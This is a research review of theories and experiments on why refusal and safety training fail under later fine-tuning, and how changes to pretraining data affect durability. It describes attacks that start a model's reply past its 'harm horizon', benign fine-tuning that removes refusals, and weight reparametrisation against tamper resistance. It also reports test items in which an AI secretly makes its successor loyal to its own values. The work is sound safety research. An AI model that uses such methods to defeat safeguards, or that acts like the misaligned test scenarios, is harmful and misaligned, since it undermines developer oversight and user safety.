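Training on a hundred harmless examples can be enough to undo refusal, but the experiments don't show why. Models may lose refusal easily because they learn it last. However, refusal training also uses little data and produces very uniform replies, and either feature could make a behaviour fragile no matter when a model learned it. Four papers offer mathematical explanations that differ on which of these features matters.

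### No signal once harm is certain

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, starts from the objective of safety training. Preference training and reinforcement learning typically minimise something like

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y)] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\text{Harm}(y)$ scores a whole answer from 0 to 1, $\lambda$ sets the weight given to harm, and the KL divergence penalises departures from the base model.

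Let $h_t$ be the harm to expect after the first $t$ tokens if the model writes the rest. Young proves that the gradient of expected harm has one term for each token:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\big]$$

The covariance is over the tokens the model might choose at position $t$. If the expected harm is the same whichever token the model chooses, the covariance is zero and the harm score provides no training signal at that position.

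Suppose a model answers a harmful request in four tokens. It starts with "Sure" or "Sorry" equally often, and "Sorry" always leads to a refusal. After "Sure", it writes "here" 80% of the time and "but" the rest of the time. "Here" always leads to a harmful answer, and "but" never does. The last two tokens only fill in details. In the table, harm information is the average squared change in expected harm when the token appears, and the gradient is for the score that the model gives the first option.

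| Token | Options | Expected harm after each | Harm information | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Sure", "Sorry" | 0.8, 0 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 2 (after "Sure") | "here", "but" | 1, 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 3 | Any | Unchanged | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Any | Unchanged | 0 | 0 |

The harm score gives no training signal for tokens 3 and 4, so the KL penalty keeps the model's predictions for them the same as the base model's. Young calls the last token that can still affect harm the "harm horizon", which is the second token in this example. An attacker who starts the reply with "Sure here" makes the model continue from past the horizon, where safety training has not changed its predictions.

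This would explain why Qi, Panda and colleagues found that chat models differ from their base models mainly over the first few tokens of a harmful answer. Young derives that, for small $\lambda$, the difference at each token is at most proportional to $\lambda^2$ times the harm information.

The gradient is exactly zero only if the model never turns back to a refusal after a harmful opening. A judge that reads the whole answer would call "Sure, here is why I won't help" harmless, for example. If the model turns back 1% of the time at token 3, the gradient there is about 0.004, a fiftieth of the gradient at token 1. It shrinks further as the model learns to refuse at token 1, because harmful openings become rare. Young covers such cases with a bound on the gradient that depends on the square root of the harm information. Later tokens therefore get a weak signal in practice, and the paper's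 claim that no amount of optimisation can make alignment deep applies only when the gradient is exactly zero.

Real networks also use the same weights at every position, so training on the first tokens changes the predictions for later ones. Young argues that these side effects are unrelated to harm. After a harmful opening, a safety-trained model should therefore make different predictions from its base model but be no more likely to switch to a refusal. The paper has no experiments, but researchers could test this prediction by giving a base model the partly written harmful answers that Qi, Panda and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat.

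Young's remedy is to reward recovery at every position, using answers that have already started to go wrong. If the base model would turn back with probability $p_0$, the best solution past the horizon turns back with probability

$$\sigma\big(\text{logit}(p_0) + \beta\big)$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the reward at that position. With $\beta = 5$, a 1% chance becomes 60%. This gives a theoretical reason why Qi, Panda and colleagues' training on replies that switch from compliance to refusal worked.

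This argument depends on how early in an answer the outcome becomes certain, not on safety training coming last, so it should apply differently to refusal and honesty. A model can make a false statement in the fifth sentence of an otherwise accurate answer, so an objective that scores truthfulness should send a signal to much later tokens. Comparing the two kinds of training token by token would be a good test.

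### Elasticity and the size of datasets

Elasticity is the claimed tendency of a fine-tuned model to return towards its pretraining behaviour. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, derive it from data compression. A model that predicts text well can compress it, because likely tokens need shorter codes. The compression rate is the compressed length divided by the original length. If each token is originally one bit and the model gives every actual next token a probability of 0.8, the code needs $-\log_2 0.8 = 0.32$ bits per token, so the rate is 0.32. Lowering the training loss lowers this rate.

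The main theorem has three datasets: a large one for pretraining ($D_1$), a small one for alignment ($D_2$) and a still smaller one for later training ($D_3$). Let $k = |D_1|/|D_2|$ and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$. As the later data grow, the normalised compression rates $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ of the first two datasets satisfy

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "proportional to, up to a constant". The change is thus inversely proportional to the size of the dataset. For Olmo 3 7B, $k$ would be about 130,000 if each safety example in supervised fine-tuning had 500 tokens. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

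The theorem assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together, so the order of training does not appear in it. Its result would be the same whether the alignment data were mixed into pretraining or added at the end.

The theorem also requires strong assumptions about the data. It models each dataset as a tree of possible responses whose branch weights follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few branches are common and most are rare. It assumes that every dataset has the same distribution and that the datasets are independent. Ji and colleagues call the choice of distribution the main theoretical limitation of their work. Using the same distribution for every dataset fits refusals badly, because most refusals start with the same few phrases, while web text is far more varied. Independence is also doubtful, because pretraining data contain many refusals.

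The direction of the effect is a more serious problem. Let $X_i$ be the weight that dataset $i$ puts on a branch. The pooled data give that branch a weight of $(kX_1 + X_2 + lX_3)/(k+1+l)$. When the first later data arrive, the average log-probability of dataset $i$ changes at the rate

$$r_i = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{X_i X_3}{kX_1+X_2}\right] - \frac{\mathbb{E}[X_i]}{k+1}$$

Multiplying $r_1$ by $k$ and adding $r_2$ cancels the fraction and leaves $\mathbb{E}[X_3]$ minus an equal average, so $k r_1 + r_2 = 0$. The alignment data therefore change $k$ times as fast as the pretraining data, but in the opposite direction, whatever the shape of the distribution. The paper's proof gives the same direction for both because it drops a term as large as the one it keeps.

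Under these assumptions, adding unrelated data makes the alignment data slightly easier to predict, because it dilutes the pretraining data that dominate the pool. The paper's formula for the alignment data gives the same result under the paper's definition of the normalised rate, which rises when compression improves. The theorem therefore supports a law about dataset size, but it doesn't show that a model loses alignment.

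### Experiments on resistance and rebound

The experiments can still be right if the theorem is wrong. Ji and colleagues first tested resistance, the idea that moving a model away from its pretraining behaviour is harder than moving it back. They fine-tuned three Llama base models on a dataset in three equal parts and saved a checkpoint after each part. They then trained one checkpoint on answers that another had written, both forwards (towards the later checkpoint) and backwards, and compared the training losses. These are five of the 27 comparisons, including the two with the smallest gaps:

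| Data | Model | Checkpoints | Loss, backwards | Loss, forwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Llama-2-7B | 1 and 3 | 0.1666 | 0.2346 |
| Alpaca | Llama-3-8B | 2 and 3 | 0.2268 | 0.3229 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-2-7B | 2 and 3 | 0.1719 | 0.1721 |
| Safe answers | Llama-2-13B | 2 and 3 | 0.2320 | 0.2327 |
| Safe answers | Llama-3-8B | 1 and 3 | 0.2277 | 0.2709 |

The backwards loss was lower in all 27 comparisons. But training loss depends on how predictable the target text is, as well as on how far the model has to move. If earlier checkpoints write simpler answers, training on those answers will give a lower loss even without any pull towards pretraining. Subtracting each checkpoint's loss on its own answers would remove this effect.

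The second test was for rebound. Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe answers or positive reviews scored higher at first, then fell faster when trained on unsafe answers or negative reviews and ended up lower than the others. After the initial drop, the decline slowed. The drop was also faster in larger Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining. The pattern was similar when negative reviews came first.

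A pull towards pretraining could explain why the scores converge, but not why the models with the most positive training end with the lowest scores. Under the spring analogy, the opposite should happen, because a larger alignment dataset should act as a stiffer spring. The second round of data also directly opposed the first, so the models may simply have learned the new behaviour. Larger and longer-trained models often learn more from a few examples, which would make their scores drop faster even without a rebound.

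### Curvature that bends the path of training

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that benign fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour because training follows a curved path. If fine-tuning instead changed billions of weights at random, we could expect it to be safe, because a random change has almost no component along any small set of directions. With 3 billion weights and 1,000 safety-sensitive directions, those directions would get about one three-millionth of the change's squared length.

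Let $F$ be the Fisher matrix for a safety skill, $P$ the projection onto its $d$ steepest directions, and $g$ the gradient of the new task's loss. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

1. *Low-rank sensitivity.* The $d$ largest eigenvalues of $F$ are at least $\lambda$, and the rest add up to at most a small $\varepsilon$. Only a few directions matter to safety.
2. *Initial orthogonality.* At the start, $\|Pg\| \le \varepsilon$, so the new task barely pushes on those directions.
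3. *Curvature coupling.* $\|F^{1/2}P\,\nabla g\,g\| \ge \gamma$. As training proceeds, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions.

After training for a time $t$, the weights have moved by

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g\,g + \dots$$

The first term barely moves the weights along the sensitive directions, but the second moves them along those directions by an amount that grows as $t^2$. Safety loss is roughly quadratic in that movement, so it grows as $t^4$. Springer and colleagues give a lower bound on the loss of order $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$.

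A model with two weights shows the effect. Its task loss is $-a - 0.1ab$, its safety loss is $50b^2$, and both weights start at zero. Training on the task loss alone changes only $a$ at first. Once $a$ has grown, raising $b$ also lowers the task loss, so $b$ grows as about $0.05t^2$, where $t$ is training time. The safety loss is 0.125 at $t = 1$ and about 2 at $t = 2$, so doubling the training time makes it 16 times larger.

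The general law is less secure than this example. Its derivation subtracts a remainder that can grow as $t^3$, and over short times, where the expansion is valid, $t^3$ is larger than $t^4$. The derivation therefore works only if the remainder is smaller than the theorem guarantees. Springer and colleagues also assume that the model starts out perfectly trained on the safety skill, though they say weaker conditions are enough.

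Their experiments do not test the growth law, and they did not measure $\gamma$ because it would take too much computation. They found that a few directions dominate the Fisher matrix for safe answers. However, they estimated the matrix from the gradients of 100 answers, so it could have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, and some concentration was guaranteed.

They also computed an overlap score, which measures how far the finished weight changes reach into the safety-sensitive directions. Then they compared it with the harmfulness of the models' replies to 520 harmful requests, which another model rated from 1 to 5. These are some of the ratings:

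| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Explicitly harmful | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

The overlap score mostly separated the benign datasets from the dangerous ones when training changed all the weights, but not when it used LoRA. The score uses only the start and end points of training, so it cannot show that the path between them was curved.

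In two of the results above, Llama's rating stayed at 1.10 after LoRA training, once on summaries and once on maths. This contradicts Springer and colleagues' conclusion that the loss of alignment is unavoidable. The results do not refute the theorem, which applies only where all three conditions hold, but they show that benign fine-tuning does not always meet those conditions.

Some earlier results also fit the theory poorly. Wei and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning still removed most refusals after they froze the weights most relevant to safety, even though freezing them should have blocked much of the movement into sensitive directions. Guo and colleagues found that the models with the flattest curvature for refusal still lost most of their refusals.

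### Rebound and driving forces

The last theory needs no sensitive weights and no pretraining dataset. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, follow the probability $S$ that a model gives an aligned answer, such as a refusal of a harmful request. In the simplest case, an answer is one token long and raising the score of one token does not affect the others. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ then changes $S$ by

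$$\Delta S = \eta\,S(1-S)\Big[\underbrace{(\tilde\pi^+-\tilde\pi^-)\cdot p}_{\text{driving force}}\;\underbrace{-\,S\sum_i(\tilde\pi_i^+)^2+(1-S)\sum_i(\tilde\pi_i^-)^2}_{\text{rebound force}}\Big]$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of tokens in the new data, and $\tilde\pi^+$ and $\tilde\pi^-$ are the model's distributions over tokens when its answer is aligned and when it is not. The driving force is positive when the new data resemble the model's aligned answers more than its other answers. The rebound force depends only on the model's current state.

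The sums of squares measure how concentrated the refusals and the compliant answers each are on a few openings. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time and its compliant answers are spread evenly over ten openings. If all its refusals use one opening, the rebound force is $-0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = -0.89$. If the refusals are also spread evenly over ten openings, the force is $-0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = -0.08$, about a tenth as strong.

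"Rebound" is a slightly misleading name, because nothing in the formula refers to pretraining. The force is zero when $S$ equals the narrowness of the non-aligned answers divided by the sum of the two narrowness terms. For the model with a single refusal phrase, this happens at a refusal rate of 9%, regardless of how its base model behaved. The force comes from the part of the gradient that lowers the probability of the model's current outputs, and it always acts alongside the driving force. The two cancel exactly if the new data match the model's own outputs, which may be why training on the original model's outputs preserved its behaviour so well in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments.

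For real answers, the theorem adds up these forces over every token. It uses a matrix, called a kernel, to describe how training on one prompt affects the answer to another. The theorem assumes that the kernel's structure stays fairly stable, which limits the theory to supervised fine-tuning on modest amounts of data. In benign fine-tuning, the kernel determines whether training on maths problems affects answers to harmful requests at all. Huang and colleagues say the kernel is too large to measure in a language model, so their experiments test the theory's qualitative predictions.

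Researchers tested the effect of narrowness by training Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to refuse the same harmful prompts in one of four ways: with a single fixed sentence, with ten fixed sentences, with refusals written by another model, or with those refusals rewritten in ten styles. They then trained the models on either unsafe answers or Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. At the same level of safety, models with narrower refusals lost safety faster, even when trained on Alpaca. The more varied refusals may also have explained more about why a request was harmful, so narrowness might not be the only difference.

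Bad behaviour that a model learns late can be as easy to reverse as good behaviour. Models trained on safe answers quickly returned to their starting level when they later trained on unsafe ones, however long the first stage had lasted. Models that had begun to misbehave more widely after training on harmful advice became well behaved again after a few steps of training on good advice.

The theory also predicts that some effect of earlier training remains after later training reverses the behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained models on safe answers for between 128 and 1,024 steps, then on unsafe answers until their safety was within half a percentage point of the starting level. When they trained the models on safe answers again, those with a longer first stage learned faster. This is better evidence of savings than the ten-example repairs by Guo and colleagues, because it compares models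 that had different amounts of earlier safety training but about the same level of safety.

The trace is visible in the models' predictions. This table gives the average log-probability per token that Gemma-2-2B assigned to the original safe answers in one of three runs, after its behaviour had returned to the starting level:

| Steps in first stage | 0 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
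| Log-probability | −1.376 | −1.152 | −1.103 | −1.064 | −1.041 |

After 1,024 steps, a typical token of a safe answer was still about 40% more likely than under the base model. Some of that gap may come from the second stage, which used answers to the same kind of prompt, but this would not easily explain why the gap grows with the length of the first stage. The other two runs gave nearly the same result. A model can behave as it did before alignment training without returning to its earlier distribution, and elasticity alone does not explain this.

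### Order, amount or narrowness?

None of the four theories makes lateness itself the cause.

| Theory | What makes a behaviour fragile | Role of training order |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient analysis | The first few tokens settle the outcome | The base model is the reference point |
| Elasticity | Little data supports it | None, since all data are pooled |
| Curvature | A few sharp directions control it, and the new task bends towards them | The skill must come before the new task |
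| Rebound and driving forces | The model expresses it in few ways | Only through the model's current state |

Elasticity would apply to any behaviour trained on little data, and the rebound theory to any narrow behaviour. The curvature theory requires safety training to come before the new task, but not after pretraining. A skill learned early in pretraining could meet the same conditions. In practice, ordinary data still involve grammar and general knowledge, but maths problems contain nothing a model should refuse.

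Some evidence suggests that lateness is not a complete explanation. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, models learned four sets of refusals at the same point in training but lost them at different speeds. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, Qwen also acquired its knowledge of news articles late, yet that knowledge survived benign fine-tuning much better than refusal did.

The order of training seems to matter, since Ung and colleagues found that task training did more damage to safety behaviour when it came after safety training than before it. The rebound theory can explain this, because the most recent training has had the most influence on the model's current state, but the elasticity theorem cannot, because it predicts the same result for both orders.

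The evidence is also mixed on whether models return to their pretraining behaviour. Bach and colleagues found that the harmless examples that most damaged refusal moved models closer to their base models. But Olmo 3 7B became safer overall during reinforcement learning that included no safety data. Olmo 3's base model gave unsafe answers more often after developers trained it by reinforcement learning on general tasks. That model had no alignment to lose, so the new tasks must have pushed it away from its pretraining behaviour. Tice and colleagues, whose work the next section covers, also found models that did not drift back towards their pretraining behaviour under benign fine-tuning.

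These results suggest that the content of the new data matters at least as much as any tendency to revert to earlier training. To separate the effect of training order from that of the amount of data, researchers could train several models on the same safety examples, varying only whether the examples come early in pretraining, throughout it or at the end, and then fine-tune all the models on the same harmless data. Elasticity's pooled model predicts no difference between them. If the models trained on the examples early kept more of their refusals, that would show that order matters apart from amount. The next section covers a theorem about training order and experiments that move safety data into pretraining.

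## Experiments that change pretraining

Researchers can test how safety behaviour depends on pretraining by changing the pretraining data, keeping later training the same and comparing the finished models. This is expensive, so the models are small by current standards, and most experiments have only one pretraining run for each version of the data. Some experiments add safety material to the pretraining data. Others remove harmful text, which sometimes makes the finished model less safe.

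### Adding safety data to pretraining

In an early experiment, Korbak and colleagues (2023) trained models with about 100 million parameters on text labelled with scores for human preferences, so that a user could later ask for the preferred kind of text. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models produced less toxic text than models that learned the preferences through fine-tuning.

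Maini and colleagues tried a broader approach on models with 1.7 billion parameters. They gave web text a harm score from 0 (safest) to 5 and made four changes:

- They had another model rewrite text with scores of 1 to 3 so that it explained the context and the risks.
- They turned text with scores of 4 and 5 into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why.
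- They turned those dialogues into articles with a moral lesson, which they call moral education.
- They inserted a special token, a harm tag, at random positions in harmful text as a warning.

The tag also allows a different way of generating text, called SafeBeam, which keeps several candidate continuations at each step and drops the half most likely to lead to a harm tag.

Before any instruction tuning, the ordinary base model complied with 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained one with 11%. All models then went through nearly the same instruction tuning, which included refusals. (Models with harm tags also received some tagged examples.) Finally, the researchers fine-tuned them on maths problems. The attack success rates after the maths training were:

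| Pretraining data | Attack success after maths training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with harm tags | About 8% |

Maini and colleagues describe attack success as near zero for every model before the maths training, though they also say the ordinary model's rate nearly quadrupled, which would mean it started at about 10%. Models can therefore refuse about equally often after safety training and still differ greatly in how well their refusals survive further training. This is good evidence that pretraining affects how durable refusals are.

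The paper is weaker evidence about which change matters most. It credits moral education with the largest gain, but in its table moral education lowered attack success by 5 points, compared with 10 for rewritten text and 8.5 for refusal dialogues. The result for harm tags probably depends on SafeBeam as well as on what the model learned. But adding the tags only during instruction tuning gave an attack success rate of about 30%, so learning them early seems to help.

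Even without the tags, the new data greatly increased how much text about harm and refusal the models were trained on, so the benefit could come from the amount of safety data rather than its early position, as the elasticity theorem would predict. Refusal was also still fragile. After training on ordinary maths problems, the model with all the other changes complied with a fifth of harmful requests.

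### When the safety data start

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same changes and model size but varied when the changes began. Each model trained on 600 billion tokens, starting with safe text only and switching to the modified data after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, or never. All models received the same instruction tuning and maths training.

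The best starting point depended on the test and on how the model generated text. Ordinary sampling here means choosing each next token at random from the ten most likely, in proportion to their probabilities.

| Test | Best start, ordinary sampling | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After maths training | 20%, with 0% also good | 0% |
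| Jailbreaks optimised against each model | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four. Starting the changes earlier did not harm general ability. The model with the earliest start averaged 37.2% on seven capability tests, compared with 36.1% for the model trained only on safe text. Models with earlier starts also complied slightly more often with harmless requests.

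Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning about language and the world before it sees safety data, because the safety data can then build on stable representations. Very early safety data might instead teach it shallow rules. For SafeBeam, they suggest that an early start gives the model more time to learn which text deserves a harm tag. They did not test these hypotheses.

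A model that starts seeing safety data later also sees less of it, so the experiment doesn't separate timing from amount. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety data did not consistently produce safer models. This rules out the simplest explanation, that more is always better, but an intermediate amount could still be best.

Once the safety data started, it continued until the end of pretraining, so no model saw it early and then continued pretraining without it. The experiment shows that when the safety data starts can matter, but it can't show whether safety behaviour lasts longer because a model learned it early.

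### Recognising harm may require seeing it

In both experiments, pretraining only on safe text made models less safe in some tests. Perhaps a model must learn what harm looks like before it can reliably refuse harmful requests. In the toy model of refusal, training only on safe text would leave the harm detector $h$ too weak.

Some evidence supports the first step of this argument. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that removing toxic text from either of two large pretraining datasets made models less likely to produce toxic text but also worse at identifying it.

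In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic data can make later training more effective. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, an online forum with a lot of abusive content. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the data, and the researchers trained two models on each mixture. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic, including instructions in the prompt, further training and steering.

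These are toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on prompts from Toxigen, a test about demographic groups:

| Method | Clean data only | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The base model trained on toxic data was more toxic, but every method then made it less toxic than the clean model. The advantage was large for preference training and steering but small for supervised fine-tuning. With weak steering, the two models predicted ordinary web text almost equally well, but strong steering damaged the model trained on toxic data more. Steering worked best with 10% toxic data and worse with higher proportions.

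Li and colleagues explain this through entanglement. A network has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. They define the entanglement of feature $i$ as its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. Suppose that the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the one for informal language. Removing one unit of toxicity then also removes 0.8 units of informality. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect is only a quarter as large, so researchers can steer against toxicity with less damage.

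In a tiny transformer with 12 features and 4 dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as its share of the data increased. The evidence from the language models is less direct. Probes for toxicity were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% toxic data than in the one trained on clean data, and more of the first model's attention heads gave very accurate probes.

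The study measures toxicity, and its evidence about harmful requests is weak. On 200 optimised jailbreaks, the models with 0% and 10% toxic data had attack success rates of 80% and 82%. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The models with toxic data also trained on more text in total, because the amount of clean text stayed the same.

Still, the idea fits the results of Maini and colleagues, whose rewritten text kept harmful topics but framed them as harmful. If recognition is what matters, a model may be able to learn it from descriptions of harm without reading the original abuse or instructions. The comparison between safe and ordinary text is less convincing on its own, since the gap was only 5 points and some of it may come from chance differences between pretraining runs, like those Chang and colleagues found.

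Recognising harmful text also can't be the whole explanation. Sam and colleagues' probe separated safe from harmful text best in the models that began training on safety data earliest, but with ordinary sampling, the models that began later were often safer. A clearer internal distinction between safe and harmful text seems to help only if the model also learns to act on it.

### Documents about how AI systems behave

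Pretraining data also contains stories, news and research about AI systems, many of which describe AI behaving badly. A model that later acts as an AI assistant might learn from this text how such an assistant is expected to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, at about $35,000 each.

The experiment compared four models, each trained on a different version of the data. One version was ordinary web text, and another left out most text about AI. The other two were ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. These documents described AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving well in one version and badly in the other. Base training used about 550 billion tokens, including midtraining. All four models then had the same supervised fine-tuning and preference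 training.

Each test question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last two columns are for post-trained models with different system prompts, which are instructions placed before the user's message. One prompt calls the model an AI assistant, and the other calls it a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

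| Pretraining data | Base model | Post-trained, "AI assistant" | Post-trained, "helpful, honest and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Most text about AI removed | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |

Adding documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, and most of it remained after post-training. Post-training alone changed the ordinary model very little unless the system prompt asked for honesty and harmlessness. Tice and colleagues note that the safety data in post-training mostly concerned misuse and toxicity, not deception or power-seeking. This is another sign that teaching a model to refuse harmful requests may do little for its other safety behaviours.

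Documents about misaligned AI made the base model slightly worse, but surprisingly, after post-training it did better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that, as with toxic text, early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to remove later. But when they added the same kind of documents only near the end of base training, the post-trained model was worse than the ordinary one, so exposure, if it helps, apparently does not help at every stage.

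Choosing at random would give 50%, and so would always choosing the first option, because the researchers tested each question in both orders. The ordinary model's 44.7% therefore does not show that it had learned to prefer misaligned actions. That model also showed the strongest preference for one position, so it may often have answered without much regard to what the options said. This makes the effect of removing text about AI hard to interpret. A rate of 9%, however, requires a consistent preference for the aligned action.

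The synthetic documents described situations close to those in the test. The researchers generated about 2,800 documents for each question in the main set. They also tested the base model on a second set of questions, based on a textbook, that had no matching documents. Its misaligned choices on this set fell from 39.6% to 5.9%. This drop rules out simple memorisation, but the same AI model wrote both sets of questions, and both concern similar risks. In another experiment, fiction about good AI characters worked much less well, perhaps because it was further from the situations in the test.

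A model can also easily appear aligned on multiple-choice questions by identifying the aligned option, without being disposed to act on it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time under a normal prompt and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. Some questions concern deception and sycophancy, so the test comes closer to measuring honesty than most experiments on pretraining do, but a model that chooses the honest option may not be honest with a user. Each version of the data had only one training run, and models trained with the aligned documents scored 2 to 4 points lower on average in capability tests.

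Adding the aligned documents only late in base training worked nearly as well in some tests. The next section covers similar training on existing base models.

### Further training of the same models

Tice and colleagues then trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of harmless data, a mixture of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. All the models stayed about as misaligned as they were after post-training. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI is the clearest test of elasticity. Its misalignment rate had fallen from 50.8% to between 21% and 27% after post-training, and it did not rebound with the further training.

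The models trained without aligned documents also kept their levels, including whatever improvement they had gained from post-training, so the stability can't be attributed to early learning. The result doesn't show that alignment learned in pretraining is much more durable than refusal, which can fail after training on 100 harmless examples.

The content of the new data is a better explanation. Training a model to answer requests discourages refusal, but training it on Python exercises does not favour either option in a question about deceiving a developer. The new data also included multiple-choice questions that the models had already seen in midtraining, which would have helped them keep answering in the test's format.

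By contrast, all four models became misaligned even on unrelated questions when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. No version of the pretraining data consistently prevented it, so a small amount of training on bad advice could override what the models had learned about good AI behaviour.

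### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Developers can try to prevent a model from learning how to cause harm, instead of teaching it to refuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data. If this works, the model still can't help an attacker who removes its refusals, because the safeguard does not depend on any behaviour learned late in training.

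The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. Before filtering the data, they had a language model list specialist terms from documents on the topic. The stricter of their two filters removed any document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of pretraining documents. For the last 50 billion tokens, the other filter used a classifier to keep harmless documents that the word list had flagged. Filtering with the list and the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

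O'Brien and colleagues measured the missing knowledge with harmless multiple-choice questions about threat-related biology. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but showed no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The researchers report that this is more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

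A model pretrained on filtered data can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt, for example by a search tool. Safeguards added after pretraining helped prevent this, but none of the defences resisted an attack that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt.

Another problem is that a model may work out harmful facts from harmless ones. *Beyond Safe Data* tests this in a world of invented drugs and their effects, using models with 135 million parameters. A statement that a drug leads to heart failure counts as acceptable, because patients need to know about side effects. The reverse statement counts as harmful, because it answers the question of what could cause heart failure in someone. After pretraining, the models learned to answer safe questions and refuse harmful ones. The researchers then tried to get harmful answers by supplying the start of the reply or by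 fine-tuning on harmless data.

| Change to pretraining data | Attack success, reply started | Attack success, after harmless training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful reverse statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful reverse statements rewritten with warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All statements about harmful effects removed | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Reverse statements removed, safety reflections added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

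Models that had never seen a harmful reverse statement could still produce one. Removing everything about harmful effects from the training data prevented this but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%. O'Brien and colleagues also removed a whole topic, biological threats, but saw no such drop in accuracy, perhaps because that topic is a tiny part of what a language model learns, while harmful effects are a large part of this small world.

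Attacks had a low success rate against a model pretrained with safety reflections (short judgments inserted after each stretch of text), and the model kept its accuracy at 75%. Its later training also used reflections, so the benefit may not come from pretraining alone. The reflections train the model to detect that its own output is unsafe and stop, but they don't remove the harmful knowledge, so the effect is closer to a deeper form of refusal than to ignorance.

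### The dispute over resistance to fine-tuning

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) challenge the claim that missing information makes a model hard to retrain in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They point out that many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function, and that gradient descent can learn faster from some than from others. An attacker can change how a model's weights represent its function before fine-tuning begins. Measured resistance may therefore depend on the form in which the developer released the weights, as well as on the information the model contains.

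A model whose output contains no information about a task can still learn the task in one training step. Suppose a model has one weight, $a$, and outputs $ax$, and the task is to output $x$, where $x$ is 1 or −1. With $a = 0$, the output is always zero. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 1 changes $a$ to 1, which solves the task.

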